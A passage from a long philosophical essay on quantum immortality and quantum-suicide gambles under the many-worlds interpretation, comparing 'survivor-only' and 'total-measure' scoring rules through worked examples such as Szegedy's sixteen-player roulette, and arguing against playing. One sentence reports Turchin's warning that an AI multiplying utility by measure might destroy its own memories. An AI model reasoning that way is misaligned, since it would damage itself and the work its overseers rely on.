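O'Brien argues that anyone who calls the survivor premise irrational must adopt one of two extra assumptions. The first is a strong notion of identity, such as David Lewis's, with a further fact about which future person is really me. The second is an axiom of value requiring a rational agent's utilities to cover all future branches, including those where it has no successor.

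O'Brien aims this argument at people such as Carroll and Wallace, who like many worlds because it assumes little beyond the quantum state. They should therefore be reluctant to add hidden facts about identity or basic facts about what it is rational to want. A theorem by Deutsch and Wallace derives the Born rule from axioms about rational choice, but O'Brien thinks it doesn't help here because it only specifies how an agent should weigh a given set of rewards. The disagreement is over whether being dead belongs in that set.

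Agents who follow the survivor premise will die in more of the total weight of branches, often for trivial prizes. O'Brien argues that this makes them worse at achieving their goals only if they wanted to survive across all the branches, and that they succeed if they only wanted to find themselves alive somewhere.

The burden of proof can also be placed on those who hold the survivor premise, that only branches where you survive count. *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* (2023) quotes Deutsch's view that the usual way of applying probabilities follows directly from quantum theory, whereas the one behind quantum immortality does not. O'Brien would reply that physics doesn't tell anyone what to value. But the survivor premise is also a claim about what agents should consider, so if that reply is right, physics can't establish the premise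 either.

The objection about hidden assumptions therefore applies only to people who say that everyone must count all the branches. Someone who cares about all the branches, but doesn't claim that rationality requires others to, needs neither a special notion of identity nor an extra axiom. O'Brien allows for this position and concludes that there may be no fact about which premise is correct. The remaining disagreement would be about what people value, which O'Brien explores through a science-fiction story.

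### The reactors that keep destroying the world

The story begins twenty years from now with the discovery of cheap, clean nuclear fusion. Twenty years later, fusion reactors produce almost all of humanity's energy. After another twenty years, physicists complete a fundamental theory that passes every test. According to the theory, the reactors should trigger vacuum decay so often that everyone can expect to be destroyed within five minutes. Yet the reactors have been running for more than two decades.

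The explanation scientists eventually agree on is that many worlds is true, the reactors constantly destroy the world, and people only find themselves in the branches that have escaped so far. (Whether survival supports many worlds is a separate question.) Those who count every branch are terrified at first, but their terror fades over decades in what looks like a stable utopia. Some want to shut the reactors down immediately, which would bring economic collapse, famine and war. Others propose a gradual phase-out, although under the theory the world will almost certainly end in the meantime. They can't agree, so the reactors keep running. A new generation grows up accepting the survivor premise, and concern about the reactors becomes a fringe position.

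O'Brien designed the story to remove the usual distractions from quantum roulette. The danger is a side effect of something useful, nobody is left to grieve, the deaths immediately follow the branching, and the odds are so extreme that luck no longer seems a satisfying explanation. O'Brien argues that if no objective fact settles the dispute, it is reasonable to prefer the attitude that people could live with. Most people in the story end up with the survivor premise.

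O'Brien anticipates the objection that these people have normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will go on as they always have, and replies that their calm could instead reveal what they really care about. This reply is hard to accept because the story follows only people whom the reactors have never harmed. Someone who has driven without a seat belt for twenty years may feel perfectly safe, even if there is only one world. That feeling reflects a long run without accidents and is little evidence of whether the driver would mind dying. Shutting the reactors down would also be expensive, and people often learn to live with dangers that are expensive to remove, which makes it harder to infer what they care about from their calm. O'Brien acknowledges that the survivor premise wins in the story for economic, social and psychological reasons, not because the argument for it is better.

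The amended premise makes the story even harder to defend, because it covers only the value that comes from an agent's own experience. A parent in the story who wants their children to live, like the gardener, wants something other than an experience. The children's deaths should therefore count at full weight in every branch the reactors destroy, even if nobody remains to mourn them. Unless the inhabitants care only about their own experience, O'Brien's premise gives them a strong reason to want the reactors closed.

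### Does a question about experience settle a choice?

O'Brien's comparison with parenthood also shows that answering a conditional question may not settle what to do. Knowing what sort of home you could give a child doesn't tell you whether to have a child. Similarly, an agent can know that all its successors would be rich if it took a gamble and still not know whether to take it, because the gamble also affects how much of its future contains any successors.

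A defender of the survivor premise can reasonably reply that, although a couple may never have a child, under many worlds the agent will have successors whatever it chooses, so it may seem that only their experiences are left to consider. Some successor will always exist, but playing can reduce the successors' total weight from 1 to 1/2 or to one in a million. To ignore that reduction, the agent must assume that the amount of survival doesn't matter so long as it is more than zero. That is an assumption about value, and answering the conditional question doesn't establish it.

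*Quantum suicide what worlds count* (2012), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, isolates the assumption by comparing two versions of a lottery. Two strangers put equal stakes into a pot, and a quantum event decides which of them wins it. In one version the loser dies instantly, and in the other the loser lives but loses the stake. The winner's position is the same in both. Kaufman argues that your preference between the two versions should depend almost entirely on whether you would rather be dead if you lost.

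On the earlier scale, life is worth 100 and death 0. If the stake is worth 10, a player who wins ends up with 110, and one who loses but survives ends up with 90. Winning and losing each have a weight of 1/2, and not playing scores 100.

| Rule | Loser dies | Loser lives |
|---|---|---|
| Total-measure rule | 55 | 100 |
| Survivor-only rule | 110 | 100 |

The survivor-only rule ranks the deadly lottery higher because the losers' absence raises the average, even though they would have had lives worth 90 and would not have wanted to die. *Quantum suicide what worlds count* compares this with average utilitarianism, the view that a population is better off when its average wellbeing is higher. Under both, removing people with good lives can count as an improvement if others have better ones.

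Mallah makes a related point by varying how long the deaths take. If the unlucky players die over several minutes, playing was clearly a bad idea. After those minutes, the survivors are in the same condition as after instant deaths, and nothing has been transferred to them from the dead. Mallah concludes that both versions are bad for the same reason: the total amount of consciousness has fallen. A defender of the survivor premise can reply that the slow version is bad because of the suffering during those minutes. Kaufman's comparison is harder to answer because nobody suffers in either version.

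Someone could consistently accept the result for the deadly lottery, but they would have to believe that it is better for a successor with a good life not to exist, simply because another successor's life is better. That is a much stranger thing to want than to find oneself alive, and very few people drawn to quantum immortality seem to have it in mind.

### What is left to the agent's values

Many worlds does allow some unusual preferences. Carroll imagines an experiment with two possible outcomes, one extremely good for everyone and the other only slightly good. In a single world, everyone would benefit equally either way. Under many worlds, people in one branch would be much better off than those in the other, and someone devoted entirely to equality might object. Carroll doesn't think inequality between branches should matter much, but can't rule the preference out. O'Brien discusses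 a case from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, in which a student who wants to study both physics and history full-time lets a quantum coin decide, and so studies physics in one branch and history in the other. O'Brien doubts that this would satisfy a real student, since each successor misses out on one of the subjects, though a person could still want it.

An agent that cares only about the quality of its successors' experience, and not about their weight, belongs in the same category. Neither quantum mechanics nor the Born rule shows that it is mistaken. Papineau and Carroll argue convincingly that most people are not like this, but their arguments are only about what people want.

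However, the agent's values can't change the weight of the fatal branches or make the survivor's later certainty a reason for acting earlier. Believing in many worlds isn't enough to justify the survivor premise, since the theory is compatible with both premises. An agent that does adopt it must still count, in every branch, whatever it cares about besides its own experience.

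## Finding what gives the weights their authority

An agent who considers every branch still has to decide how much weight to give each one. The Born rule assigns weights, but under many worlds it is unclear why anyone should use them. In a single world, people give an unlikely outcome less consideration because it probably won't happen. But if every outcome happens, a branch with weight 0.01 is as real as one with weight 0.99, and an injury hurts just as much in either. Both scoring rules face this problem, because the survivor-only rule also uses squared amplitudes, which it divides by their total.

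### Caring without uncertainty

The philosopher Simon Saunders tried to restore a role for uncertainty. Suppose Alice is about to measure a spin. One of her successors will see "up" and another "down", but nobody will see both. Saunders argued that Alice can't anticipate both experiences at once, so she should expect to become one of the two successors and be unsure which.

In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) replied that Alice has nothing to be unsure about. She knows she will have one successor who sees "up" and another who sees "down". Asking which one she will become assumes that she will become only one of them, just as asking exactly where an electron is assumes that it has an exact position.

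Greaves thinks Alice can choose sensibly without any uncertainty. People with one future care about the person who will live it, and people with several futures have the same reason to care about each of their successors. But they need some way to balance the interests of different successors. In Greaves's example, someone who hates olives can sign a form before a spin measurement. If they sign, the spin-up successor has to eat olives and the spin-down successor gets chocolate. If they don't sign, neither gets anything.

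Greaves proposes that a rational agent cares about its successors in proportion to their squared amplitudes. These weights form the caring measure, and each one represents how much the agent cares about a branch, not the chance of ending up there. Suppose signing gives chocolate, worth 10, to the spin-down successor, and olives, worth −10, to the spin-up successor. If "down" has weight 0.64, the value of signing is (0.64 × 10) − (0.36 × 10) = 2.8, so the person should sign. Someone in a single world with the same odds would do the same calculation, but in Greaves's view the person here signs because they care more about the spin-down successor. She suggests that we can think of there being more of that successor, although both are equally real.

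Just after the split, before looking at the result, each successor is uncertain which branch they are in. Some philosophers use this uncertainty to justify the weights, arguing that the person before the split should adopt whatever strategy the successors would rationally choose. Greaves accepts this argument but thinks it obscures the real reason for the weights. It also helps little with quantum roulette, because if death is instantaneous, the fatal branch has no successor to be uncertain. The caring measure avoids this problem because it belongs to the person making the choice, who is alive to care about all the branches.

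### From axioms to squared amplitudes

Greaves's proposal explains what the weights could mean, but not why squared amplitude is the right choice. In 1999 Deutsch argued that rationality requires it, and Wallace developed the argument into what is now the Deutsch-Wallace theorem. It concerns an agent who is choosing between quantum bets. Each bet specifies a quantum state, a quantity to measure and a reward for each result. In Greaves's account, the agent's preferences must satisfy three kinds of axiom:

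1. *Ordinary rules of rational choice.* For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.
2. *Physicality.* If two descriptions refer to the same physical situation, the agent is indifferent between them.
3. *Measurement neutrality.* If two bets have the same state, measured quantity and rewards, the agent doesn't care how the experimenter carries out the measurement.

Eleanor March notes that Wallace regards the proof as essentially an argument from symmetry. *Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace 2005), an unpublished paper that Wallace has warned he may no longer endorse, gives a simple illustration. An agent can bet that a particle will decay or that it won't. The particle decays in one branch and not in the other, and a further process then erases every trace of the decay and of which bet the agent chose. Either bet leaves one branch with the money and one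 without. If the branches have equal weight, both bets lead to the same final state, so an agent who only wants the money has no reason to prefer either. The agent must therefore give decay and no decay equal weight in its decisions.

The case of unequal weights builds on this one. Suppose "up" has weight 2/3 and "down" has weight 1/3. The experimenter can link the particle to a second system so that "up" divides into two results, each with weight 1/3. The agent must treat all three results equally, and two of them count as "up", so "up" gets 2/3. Measurement neutrality then requires the same answer when the experimenter measures the particle directly. The same method works for any fraction, and weights that are not fractions need a further step.

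According to the theorem, a rational agent ranks bets by the sum Σ wᵢV(rᵢ), where wᵢ is the squared amplitude of result i and V(rᵢ) is the value the agent places on its reward. This is surprisingly strong, because it requires all rational agents to give quantum results the same weights, whereas in ordinary decision theory two reasonable people with the same evidence can disagree about the probability of rain tomorrow. Agents can still value whatever they like, including, in Greaves's example, dancing in the rain.

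Greaves thinks measurement neutrality is the weak point. On a simple picture of branching, the direct measurement produces two branches and the indirect one produces three. An agent that cares equally about every branch would give "up" 1/2 in the first case and 2/3 in the second, so the choice of measurement would matter to it. Greaves rejects this way of caring because there is no definite number of branches to count, but she notes that rejecting it doesn't prove measurement neutrality. She treats the Born rule as close to a basic principle of rational choice, supported by the lack of plausible rivals. Self-interest is similar, since it is hard to give a deeper reason why anyone should care about the future person who will have their memories.

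Mallah (2008, *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*) objects that if branch counting fails, perhaps no rule is correct. Mallah also mentions a rival rule from the philosopher David Albert, which multiplies each branch's squared amplitude by the mass of the observer in it, so that heavier successors matter more. Hardly anyone would want to follow this rule, but it doesn't require counting branches.

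Wallace's *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009) replaces the disputed assumption with a new set of ten. Mandolesi's *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) finds that the formal versions of some axioms differ significantly from the principles Wallace defends in words, and concludes that the proof does not show that it would be rational to follow the Born rule. The theorem is therefore best seen as showing how well the Born rule fits with other plausible principles, which is roughly Greaves's view, and someone can reject those principles without making a mistake in physics.

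### Whether death is one of the rewards

Even if we accept the axioms, the theorem ranks bets only after someone has specified what the agent gets in each branch. If death counts as an outcome with a value, the theorem leads to the total-measure rule, which favoured declining by 100 to 55 in the earlier example. If death doesn't count as an outcome, half the weight of the bet has no reward attached, and the theorem doesn't apply until someone decides how to treat that half.

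Greaves's principle has the same gap. She writes that agents should care about successors in proportion to their "relative" squared amplitudes. If every branch contains a successor, the weights add up to 1 and "relative" makes no difference. If some branches contain none, the agent could compare each successor's weight with the total for all branches or with the total for only the branches that contain successors. These options give the same two scoring rules as before. Greaves acknowledges that caring about all one's successors does not directly settle how to choose between actions that produce different numbers of them.

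Wallace comes closer to an argument against playing. The Dominance axiom in the 2005 paper requires an agent to prefer one future to another if the two have the same branches and the first contains an extra reward. If one device gives the player the prize in every branch, and another gives the prize in branches with half the total weight and kills the player in the rest, Dominance favours the first. The survivor-only rule scores both at 110, so a player who follows it would pay nothing to swap the deadly device for the safe one.

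But Wallace doesn't present this as a refutation. He describes himself as sceptical about quantum roulette and leaves open whether playing could be rational. He can leave it open because the exception arises only when death is instantaneous and the player cares only about their own feelings, and the experiments that support quantum mechanics don't meet these conditions. He does reject quantum immortality in his 2012 book, where, according to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, he argues that we have no compelling reason to make an exception for our own survival.

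### Finkelstein's three agents

The diachronic consistency axiom in Wallace's 2009 proof causes more trouble for the survivor-only rule. It concerns agents whose successors will face further choices. If at least one successor prefers plan H to plan H′, and none prefers H′, the original agent must also prefer H.

Suppose an agent splits into two successors of equal weight, one with a life worth 110 and the other with a life worth 90. The richer successor can now take a gamble that kills it with weight 1/2 and otherwise raises the value of its life to 112. Under the survivor-only rule, that successor should accept, because 112 is more than 110. But the original agent has to average over both successors:

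Richer successor declines: (1/2 × 110) + (1/2 × 90) = 100

Richer successor gambles: [(1/4 × 112) + (1/2 × 90)] ÷ 3/4 ≈ 97.3

So the original agent wants its successor to decline, even though both follow the same rule. Under the total-measure rule, both prefer that the successor decline, because gambling would reduce the successor's score from 110 to 56 and the original agent's from 100 to 73.

Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, thinks it is not irrational to disagree with your own successors in this way. The paper describes three agents who depart from the Born rule without seeming irrational.

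The Egalitarian wants its successors to have similar rewards. It prefers a game that pays $2 or $3 with equal weight to one that pays $1 or $4, although both average $2.50. This can violate diachronic consistency, just as a grandparent may want all the cousins to do equally well while each parent cares only about their own child. Finkelstein adds that agents who follow the Born rule also have a concern their successors don't share, because after the split nobody cares how much weight their own branch has. Wallace concedes that isolated conflicts between an agent and its successors might not be irrational, but he thinks widespread ones would make agency impossible. A survivor-only agent has such conflicts only when deadly gambles are on offer, so diachronic consistency doesn't settle the matter either.

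The Optimist judges a game solely by its largest reward. Finkelstein makes this seem more reasonable by imagining an Optimist so frail that the disappointment of getting anything less would be instantly fatal. All the survivors would then have the largest reward. This is the survivor-only rule applied to an agent for whom every game is deadly.

The Optimist also violates a continuity axiom, which requires that very small changes in a game don't reverse a clear preference. If a game pays $1 with weight ε and nothing otherwise, the Optimist values it at $1 however small ε is, but at nothing if ε is exactly zero. Wallace objects that nobody could follow such a rule in practice, because it would require distinguishing a minute weight from zero. The survivor-only rule has the same defect, because its score for quantum roulette stays at 110 as the surviving weight shrinks towards zero, but at zero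 there is no score.

The Stoic exploits this imprecision. Nobody can know that an outcome has a weight of exactly zero, so the Stoic assumes that every game has some branch where a freak quantum event gives it all the money in the universe. Because it expects this result whatever it does, it likes all games equally. This indifference satisfies all of Wallace's axioms, because a ranking in which everything ties is both consistent and continuous. Yet the Stoic would rather have a dollar than nothing. Finkelstein concludes that Wallace would need another axiom to exclude it.

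The Stoic is a clever counterexample to the theorem, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to play quantum roulette, because it has no reason to prefer playing to declining. Only the frail Optimist favours playing, because it ignores the branches in which it dies. Finkelstein's agents therefore weaken the case that the Born rule is compulsory, but they give no new reason to ignore those branches.

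### Price on people in low-weight branches

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, asks why weight should matter at all. He imagines losing a leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A hospital offers to copy his remaining leg and attach the copy, and he is happy to accept the small risks of surgery. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. Price now feels much worse about the operation, and learning that the other ward is in a branch with very low weight doesn't help.

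Price argues that in a single world we can ignore the unlucky patient because we are confident that he won't exist. Under many worlds he does exist. The comparison with ordinary uncertainty fails here because a low weight can't justify ignoring him in the way that confidence in his non-existence did.

Price thinks decisions under many worlds resemble sharing things fairly within a group. Suppose a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second option is better for six children and worse for none, but many people would call it unjust. If that view is reasonable, even Dominance can fail. Price also argues that the Born rule is just one way to rank whole quantum states, and that an agent that ranks them differently need not be irrational.

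Greaves answered that the successors in different branches are all the same agent, unlike a group of children. Price replied that this makes no difference to decision theory. Someone on their deathbed can sensibly choose between futures they won't be there to see, because the choice depends on what they want now.

This reply makes it harder to justify leaving out the fatal branches. Price does include a preference for quantum roulette among those an agent might have, describing it as a trade of "quantity" for "quality", and he is right that nothing in his argument forbids it. But the principles he finds most attractive would usually count more strongly against the game than the Born rule does. One is that we shouldn't knowingly let any descendant fall below some baseline for the sake of modest gains to others. If death falls below the baseline, even a very small weight on the fatal branches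 could rule out playing.

### How the odds can stay at 1 while measure falls

In *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, Mallah doesn't rely on the Deutsch-Wallace theorem. Mallah assumes that, for whatever reason, the amount of consciousness in a branch is proportional to its squared amplitude. This amount is its measure. Mallah then defines a separate quantity:

Effective probability of an outcome = measure of observers who see it ÷ total measure of observers

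Suppose a variant of the roulette kills the player with weight 1/2, pays a prize with weight 1/4 and does nothing with weight 1/4.

| Outcome | Measure of living players afterwards | Effective probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| No prize | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Death | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1 |

The effective probability of the prize is twice its original weight, but the measure of the copies who win has not increased. After ten rounds at even odds of survival, the player's effective probability of being alive is still 1, but the remaining measure is 1/1024.

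Tappenden suggested that in deadly cases a person's expectations, and so their utilities, might stop following the weights of the branches. Mallah thinks this would make sense only if total measure stayed constant, so that the survivors somehow gained the consciousness that the others lost. But nothing in the fatal branch affects the surviving one. And if a single surviving branch could hold the whole original measure, a harmless spin measurement, which leaves observers in both branches, would double the amount of consciousness. Making such measurements would then be morally similar to having babies. Mallah clearly regards this as absurd, and it is a good reason to reject the idea that total measure is conserved.

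Mallah expects most people who believe in many worlds to want something like this:

U = Σᵢ Σₚ mᵢₚqᵢₚ

Here i stands for a branch and p for a person or animal in it. mᵢₚ is the measure of that individual's consciousness, and qᵢₚ is their quality of life per unit of measure, as the agent values it. If timing matters, the agent also adds up the result over time. More people would not always be better. In Mallah's example, doubling the Earth's population might cut the time the planet remains habitable to a quarter, which would halve the total even if nobody's quality of life fell.

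For a lone player of the original roulette, the formula gives 1/2 × 110 = 55, the same as the total-measure rule. But in the formula a dead player has zero measure and contributes nothing, whereas the total-measure rule lets the agent choose a value for death. The formula also counts other people, so a friend's grief lowers the total in the branches where the player dies.

It also makes Mallah's slow version of the roulette, where the unlucky players take several minutes to die, easier to analyse. Suppose a player has 40 good years left, each worth 1. Declining scores 40. Ignoring the prize, playing scores 20 for the survivors, minus something for the pain of the dying. If death is instant, the pain disappears, but the score only rises to 20. Someone who thinks the slow version is terrible and the instant version is harmless must attribute the whole difference to a few minutes of pain and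 give no weight to the 20 lost years.

Mallah admits that no utility function is correct or incorrect, but argues that people drawn to quantum immortality have misunderstood what they want. Mallah asked many of them questions such as whether they would like to extend their lives by reliving exactly the same moments, and concluded that they all wanted more measure and wrongly believed the roulette wouldn't reduce it. This is informal evidence collected by a committed opponent. Someone could also want more moments in one life without wanting more weight in parallel branches, so the question doesn't quite test the right preference.

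### Whether merging could replace the lost measure

One of Turchin's two replies to the argument from falling measure is that some preferences don't depend on measure. A person might only want at least one version of themselves to exist, and that person loses nothing when measure falls. Other goals do depend on how many worlds go well. If a mother who needs $1,000 for her child's treatment plays a deadly lottery that she wins in a tenth of the worlds, the child has neither treatment nor mother in the other nine tenths.

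Mallah would agree that an agent could want there to be at least one survivor. But that gives it no reason to play, because declining also leaves at least one survivor. Wanting at least one *rich* survivor gives it little reason to play in a big world, which already contains rich continuations of the agent whatever it does. A preference that ignores measure altogether tends to make an agent as indifferent as the Stoic.

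Turchin's other reply is that lost measure can be regained. Two women called Alice might live in different timelines with identical memories, except that one had a green cup as a child and the other a yellow one. If both forget the cup in old age, Turchin argues, they become the same person, with twice the measure that either had before. Each further bit forgotten doubles the measure again, if the alternatives were equally common. Forgetting a kilobit would multiply it by about 10^300, enough to offset 1,000 rounds of roulette at even odds. Dying minds usually become simpler, so they could gain measure this way as fast as they lose it.

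This works only if having the same information is enough to be the same person. If identity depends on a causal link, the two Alices remain two people with similar minds. Turchin also limits the reply mainly to big worlds, because it is unclear whether timelines can merge this way under the many-worlds interpretation.

Even if we grant the view of identity, forgetting creates no new consciousness. If each Alice starts with a measure of 1, the total is 2 both before and after they forget. If one then dies, the total falls to 1. Turchin can describe this as a return to Alice's original measure, but Mallah's formula adds up everyone's measure, so it gives a loss of half.

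Merging doesn't favour the risky action either. The survivors of a clean, instantaneous roulette keep all their memories, so they don't merge with anyone. People who decline to play will also grow old and forget things, and will gain whatever measure forgetting brings. Playing could come out ahead only if it made the survivors forget more, and then the benefit would come from the forgetting. Turchin recognises that it would be absurd to reward people for destroying their own memories, and warns that an artificial intelligence that multiplied utility by measure might actually destroy its own. Even an agent that accepted this reasoning should avoid the roulette, because after forgetting one bit it would have a measure of 2 if it declined to play, but only 1 if it played at even odds.

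## Working the numbers for a deadly gamble

Dollar amounts make it easier to see how much the two scoring rules differ. *Quantum Russian Roulette*, a LessWrong post by Szegedy (2009), describes a game for sixteen players. Each stakes $50,000 and receives a different four-digit binary code. While they are all unconscious, the organiser flips a quantum coin four times. The player whose code comes up survives and takes the pot of $800,000, a net gain of $750,000. The other fifteen die without waking. Szegedy assumes that none of the players has family or close friends. He reasons that, since every player wins in some branch, each will only experience going into a room and waking up $750,000 richer.

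Let L be the value in dollars that a player puts on life as it stands, including the $50,000, and let death count as 0. Declining scores L under both rules. The total-measure rule favours playing only if:

(1/16)(L + 750,000) + (15/16)(0) > L

L + 750,000 > 16L

750,000 > 15L

L < 50,000

So the rule favours the game only for someone who values their whole life at less than the stake. People sometimes feel that way when they are depressed, but depression is treatable, and the feeling is a reason to get help. The number of players makes no difference. If n players each stake s, the survivor gains (n − 1)s, and the same algebra gives L < s. For most people, extra money matters less the richer they get, which puts the break-even value of L below s.

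Under the survivor-only rule, playing scores:

[(1/16)(L + 750,000)] ÷ (1/16) = L + 750,000

This is more than L whatever L is, so the rule favours playing even for someone whose life is going extremely well.

A commenter on Szegedy's post objected that the game creates no value and only redistributes it unjustly among a player's future selves. That is true of the money, since the losers give up $50,000 with weight 15/16 and the winner gains $750,000 with weight 1/16, and both come to $46,875. But the losers also lose the rest of their lives, which nobody gains. By the total-measure rule, playing costs (15/16)(L − 50,000), or $890,625 for someone who values life at $1 million.

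The same commenter warned that the outcome is much worse if the theory behind the game is wrong. This matters even to an agent that follows the survivor-only rule, because in a single world it would probably die. If it counts death as 0 in that case and L is $1 million, playing is worth $1,750,000 if many worlds is true and $109,375 if it is false, so the agent should decline unless it is more than 54% confident in many worlds. With L at $10 million, it would need to be about 93% confident. The value the agent places on its life therefore affects its decision under the survivor-only rule unless it is certain that many worlds is true.

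Szegedy defended the game against an objection from Vladimir Nesov by giving a large negative value to *total* death, meaning death in every branch. This preference gives a player a reason to choose quantum coins over a digit of pi, which would kill the same players in every branch. But neither playing with quantum coins nor declining incurs the penalty, so the player is still comparing L with (L + 750,000)/16.

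### When the device fails

Szegedy also suggests a one-player version in which the player enters a lottery and survives only by winning. The odds against winning are much longer, and a device that occasionally fails becomes a serious problem even under the survivor-only rule.

Suppose the chance of winning is 1 in 2,000,000, and once in a million times the device leaves a loser alive but badly injured. Of 2,000,000 equal parts of the total weight, about one contains a winner, two contain an injured loser, and the rest contain a dead player. The survivor-only rule keeps only the first three parts, so the chance of injury among survivors is two in three. A 2011 post that uses these figures gives this chance as one in three, but that is the winner's share.

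In general, if w is the chance of winning and f is the device's failure rate:

share of survivors who are injured = (1 − w)f ÷ [w + (1 − w)f]

| Chance of winning | Failure rate | Injured share of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0015% |
| 1 in 16 | 1 in 100 | 13% |
| 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 67% |
| 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 99.995% |

The share of survivors who are injured depends on how the failure rate compares with the chance of winning. When winning is unlikely, about half the survivors are injured if the two are equal, and most are injured if the failure rate is higher. A small injured share means only that nearly all the losers are dead, so it doesn't make a game safe.

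The sixteen-player game led to a long argument about this in the comments on *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience*, a reply to Szegedy's post. One commenter thought a player should expect about a 15/16 chance of injury, because a loser can experience only the device's failure. Szegedy and another commenter answered with the formula above, which gives a chance of injury given survival of only about 15 in a million if the device fails once in a million times. Szegedy added that players needn't worry about this risk if it was below the ordinary risk of serious injury in an hour.

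The correction is right for an agent that looks ahead to the end of the game and divides by the surviving weight once. The first commenter then proposed a variant in which the losers wake up and learn the result before they die. In this variant, 15/16 of the weight goes to people who hear that they have lost, and any of them who survive are injured. An agent that divides again at each moment would therefore put the chance of injury at the original figure of 15/16. The reply in the thread was that waking the losers changes nothing, which is true only if the agent divides once. The same ambiguity arose with the patient who slowly fades away, but here it changes the chance of injury from 15 in a million to 15 in 16. The total-measure rule doesn't divide, so it gives only one answer, that the losers have 15/16 of the weight and almost all of them die.

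Failure is a practical problem for the survivor-only rule, but a large enough prize can outweigh it. If one survivor in three won and became rich enough, the average over the survivors would still be higher than the value of declining.

The total-measure rule can also fail because of rare branches. *One world versus many* (2009) points out that anyone trying to maximise utility weighted by the Born rule must check whether any branches with tiny weights are extremely good or bad. The paper's example is a set of branches with weights 2⁻ⁿ and utilities −3ⁿ. Each branch has half the weight of the one before but is three times as bad, so the weighted sum falls without limit and the rule gives no score. This doesn't happen in Szegedy's game, because every outcome has a modest, finite value. An injury with a weight of one in a million changes the score very little, since death already dominates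 it.

Several commenters brought up Robin Hanson's "mangled worlds" proposal, in which heavier branches can destroy branches of very low weight by interacting with them. If that is right, a sufficiently unlikely win might leave no surviving branch. Szegedy took this objection more seriously than any other in the thread but thought the proposal made the physics uglier. The proposal is too speculative to add much support to the case against playing, which doesn't depend on it.

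### What the killing adds

If the device never fails, we can compare Szegedy's game with an ordinary lottery that has the same stakes, quantum coins and prize but lets the losers live. In both, the player wins $750,000 with weight 1/16. With the remaining weight of 15/16, the player dies in Szegedy's game but only loses $50,000 in the lottery. So for anyone who would rather lose $50,000 than die, the lottery is just as good in the winning branches and better in all the others.

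This is a dominance argument, the kind of reasoning in Wallace's Dominance axiom. *Quantum suicide what worlds count* makes it for a two-player lottery. The argument needs fewer assumptions than the total-measure calculation, whose break-even value of $50,000 depends on the Born rule and on measuring a life in dollars. It works with any weighting that gives the losing branches some weight, so an agent that counted every branch equally, or gave extra weight to heavier observers, would still prefer the harmless lottery. The winner's wealth or misery doesn't matter either, because the winner is the same in both games.

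The two arguments give the same threshold because the harmless lottery is fair. Its average payout is zero, so it scores L, the same as declining:

(1/16)(L + 750,000) + (15/16)(L − 50,000) = L

The deadly game replaces L − 50,000 with 0. That is an improvement only if L − 50,000 is negative, meaning that a player who lost the money would be better off dead.

Unlike the harmless lottery, the deadly game guarantees that anyone who wakes up will be rich, but only because it kills those who would have woken up poor. An agent that follows the survivor-only rule can still prefer the deadly game, as it did in the two-player version.

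### If nobody is left to grieve

Mallah reports that people who have considered playing decide against it mainly out of concern for those they would leave behind. Fear of surviving with injuries comes next, followed by doubts about many worlds and then doubts about the argument itself. The first reason would be enough for most people.

Other people can matter to the winner as well. One of Szegedy's commenters imagined a society dividing into groups of sixteen to play. Every winner would wake up rich in a world that had lost fifteen sixteenths of its population. Few people would be left to produce anything, and many of them would want to retire, so the winners might be poorer in real terms. Even the survivor-only rule counts this loss, because the survivors bear it.

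We can test whether grief is the only objection by changing the game so that if one player's ticket loses, everyone on Earth dies at once, without warning. No one is bereaved in any branch, and no survivor lives in a ruined society. If grief were the only problem with the original game, this version would be better, but almost everyone would think it far worse.

The remaining loss is the lives themselves. Let V be the combined value of everyone's lives. At odds of 1 in 2,000,000, the total-measure rule would favour this lottery only if the prize were worth about two million times V. The survivor-only rule favours it for any prize, but only if the agent cares about nothing except its own experience. As in O'Brien's reactor story, anyone who wants other people to live has a reason to refuse. Mallah also warns that believers could go from risking their own lives to killing other people, thinking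 that the victims will find themselves somewhere better.

*Quantum Suicide in Many-Worlds Implies P=NP* (Baumann and Rolandi, 2026), an April Fools' paper, applies the same idea to computing. NP is the class of problems whose answers are easy to check but may be very hard to find, such as splitting a large number into its prime factors. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. In the paper's scenario, a quantum device guesses an answer at random and checks it, and every observer in the universe dies unless the guess is right. If only the experimenter died, outsiders would almost always see a failed guess and a dead experimenter. When all observers share the same fate, the only survivors are those who saw the first guess succeed, and they all conclude that hard problems are easy.

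With n binary digits to guess and one correct answer, there are 2ⁿ equally weighted possibilities, and everyone dies in all but one. Baumann and Rolandi joke that the exponential growth is "merely displaced: from runtime to body count". This is a version of the total-measure objection. The survivors save a great deal of computing time, but only because the calculation leaves out the branches where everyone died.

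The idea has a more serious precedent in Aaronson (2005), *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, which calls it "anthropic computing". If a puzzle has no solution, every guess is fatal, so Aaronson adds a branch of weight 2⁻²ⁿ in which the device does nothing. If a solution exists, the branches that find it have a total weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ or more, so hardly any survivors are in the do-nothing branch. If there is no solution, all the survivors are in that branch, and they can infer that the puzzle is unsolvable.

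A faulty device can produce the same kind of branch. Suppose it fails once in a million uses. For a puzzle with 20 binary digits and one solution, the chance of guessing correctly is also about one in a million, so roughly half the survivors would be alive because of a fault and would have learned nothing. An ordinary computer could check all million possibilities almost immediately. It could not feasibly search 100 digits, but the chance of a correct guess would then be about 1 in 10³⁰, and only about one survivor in 10²⁴ would have the answer.

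## Choosing a policy when every computation is real

Szegedy's players face one choice in one quantum state, but if every possible computation is real, an agent has copies in an enormous number of programs. Many of those copies face what looks like the same choice, and none can tell which program it is in. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is an attempt to say how an agent in that position should choose. Under UDT, the agent should pick the policy that scores best by the weights it held before observing anything, and then follow that policy whatever it observes.

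### Programs that contain the agent

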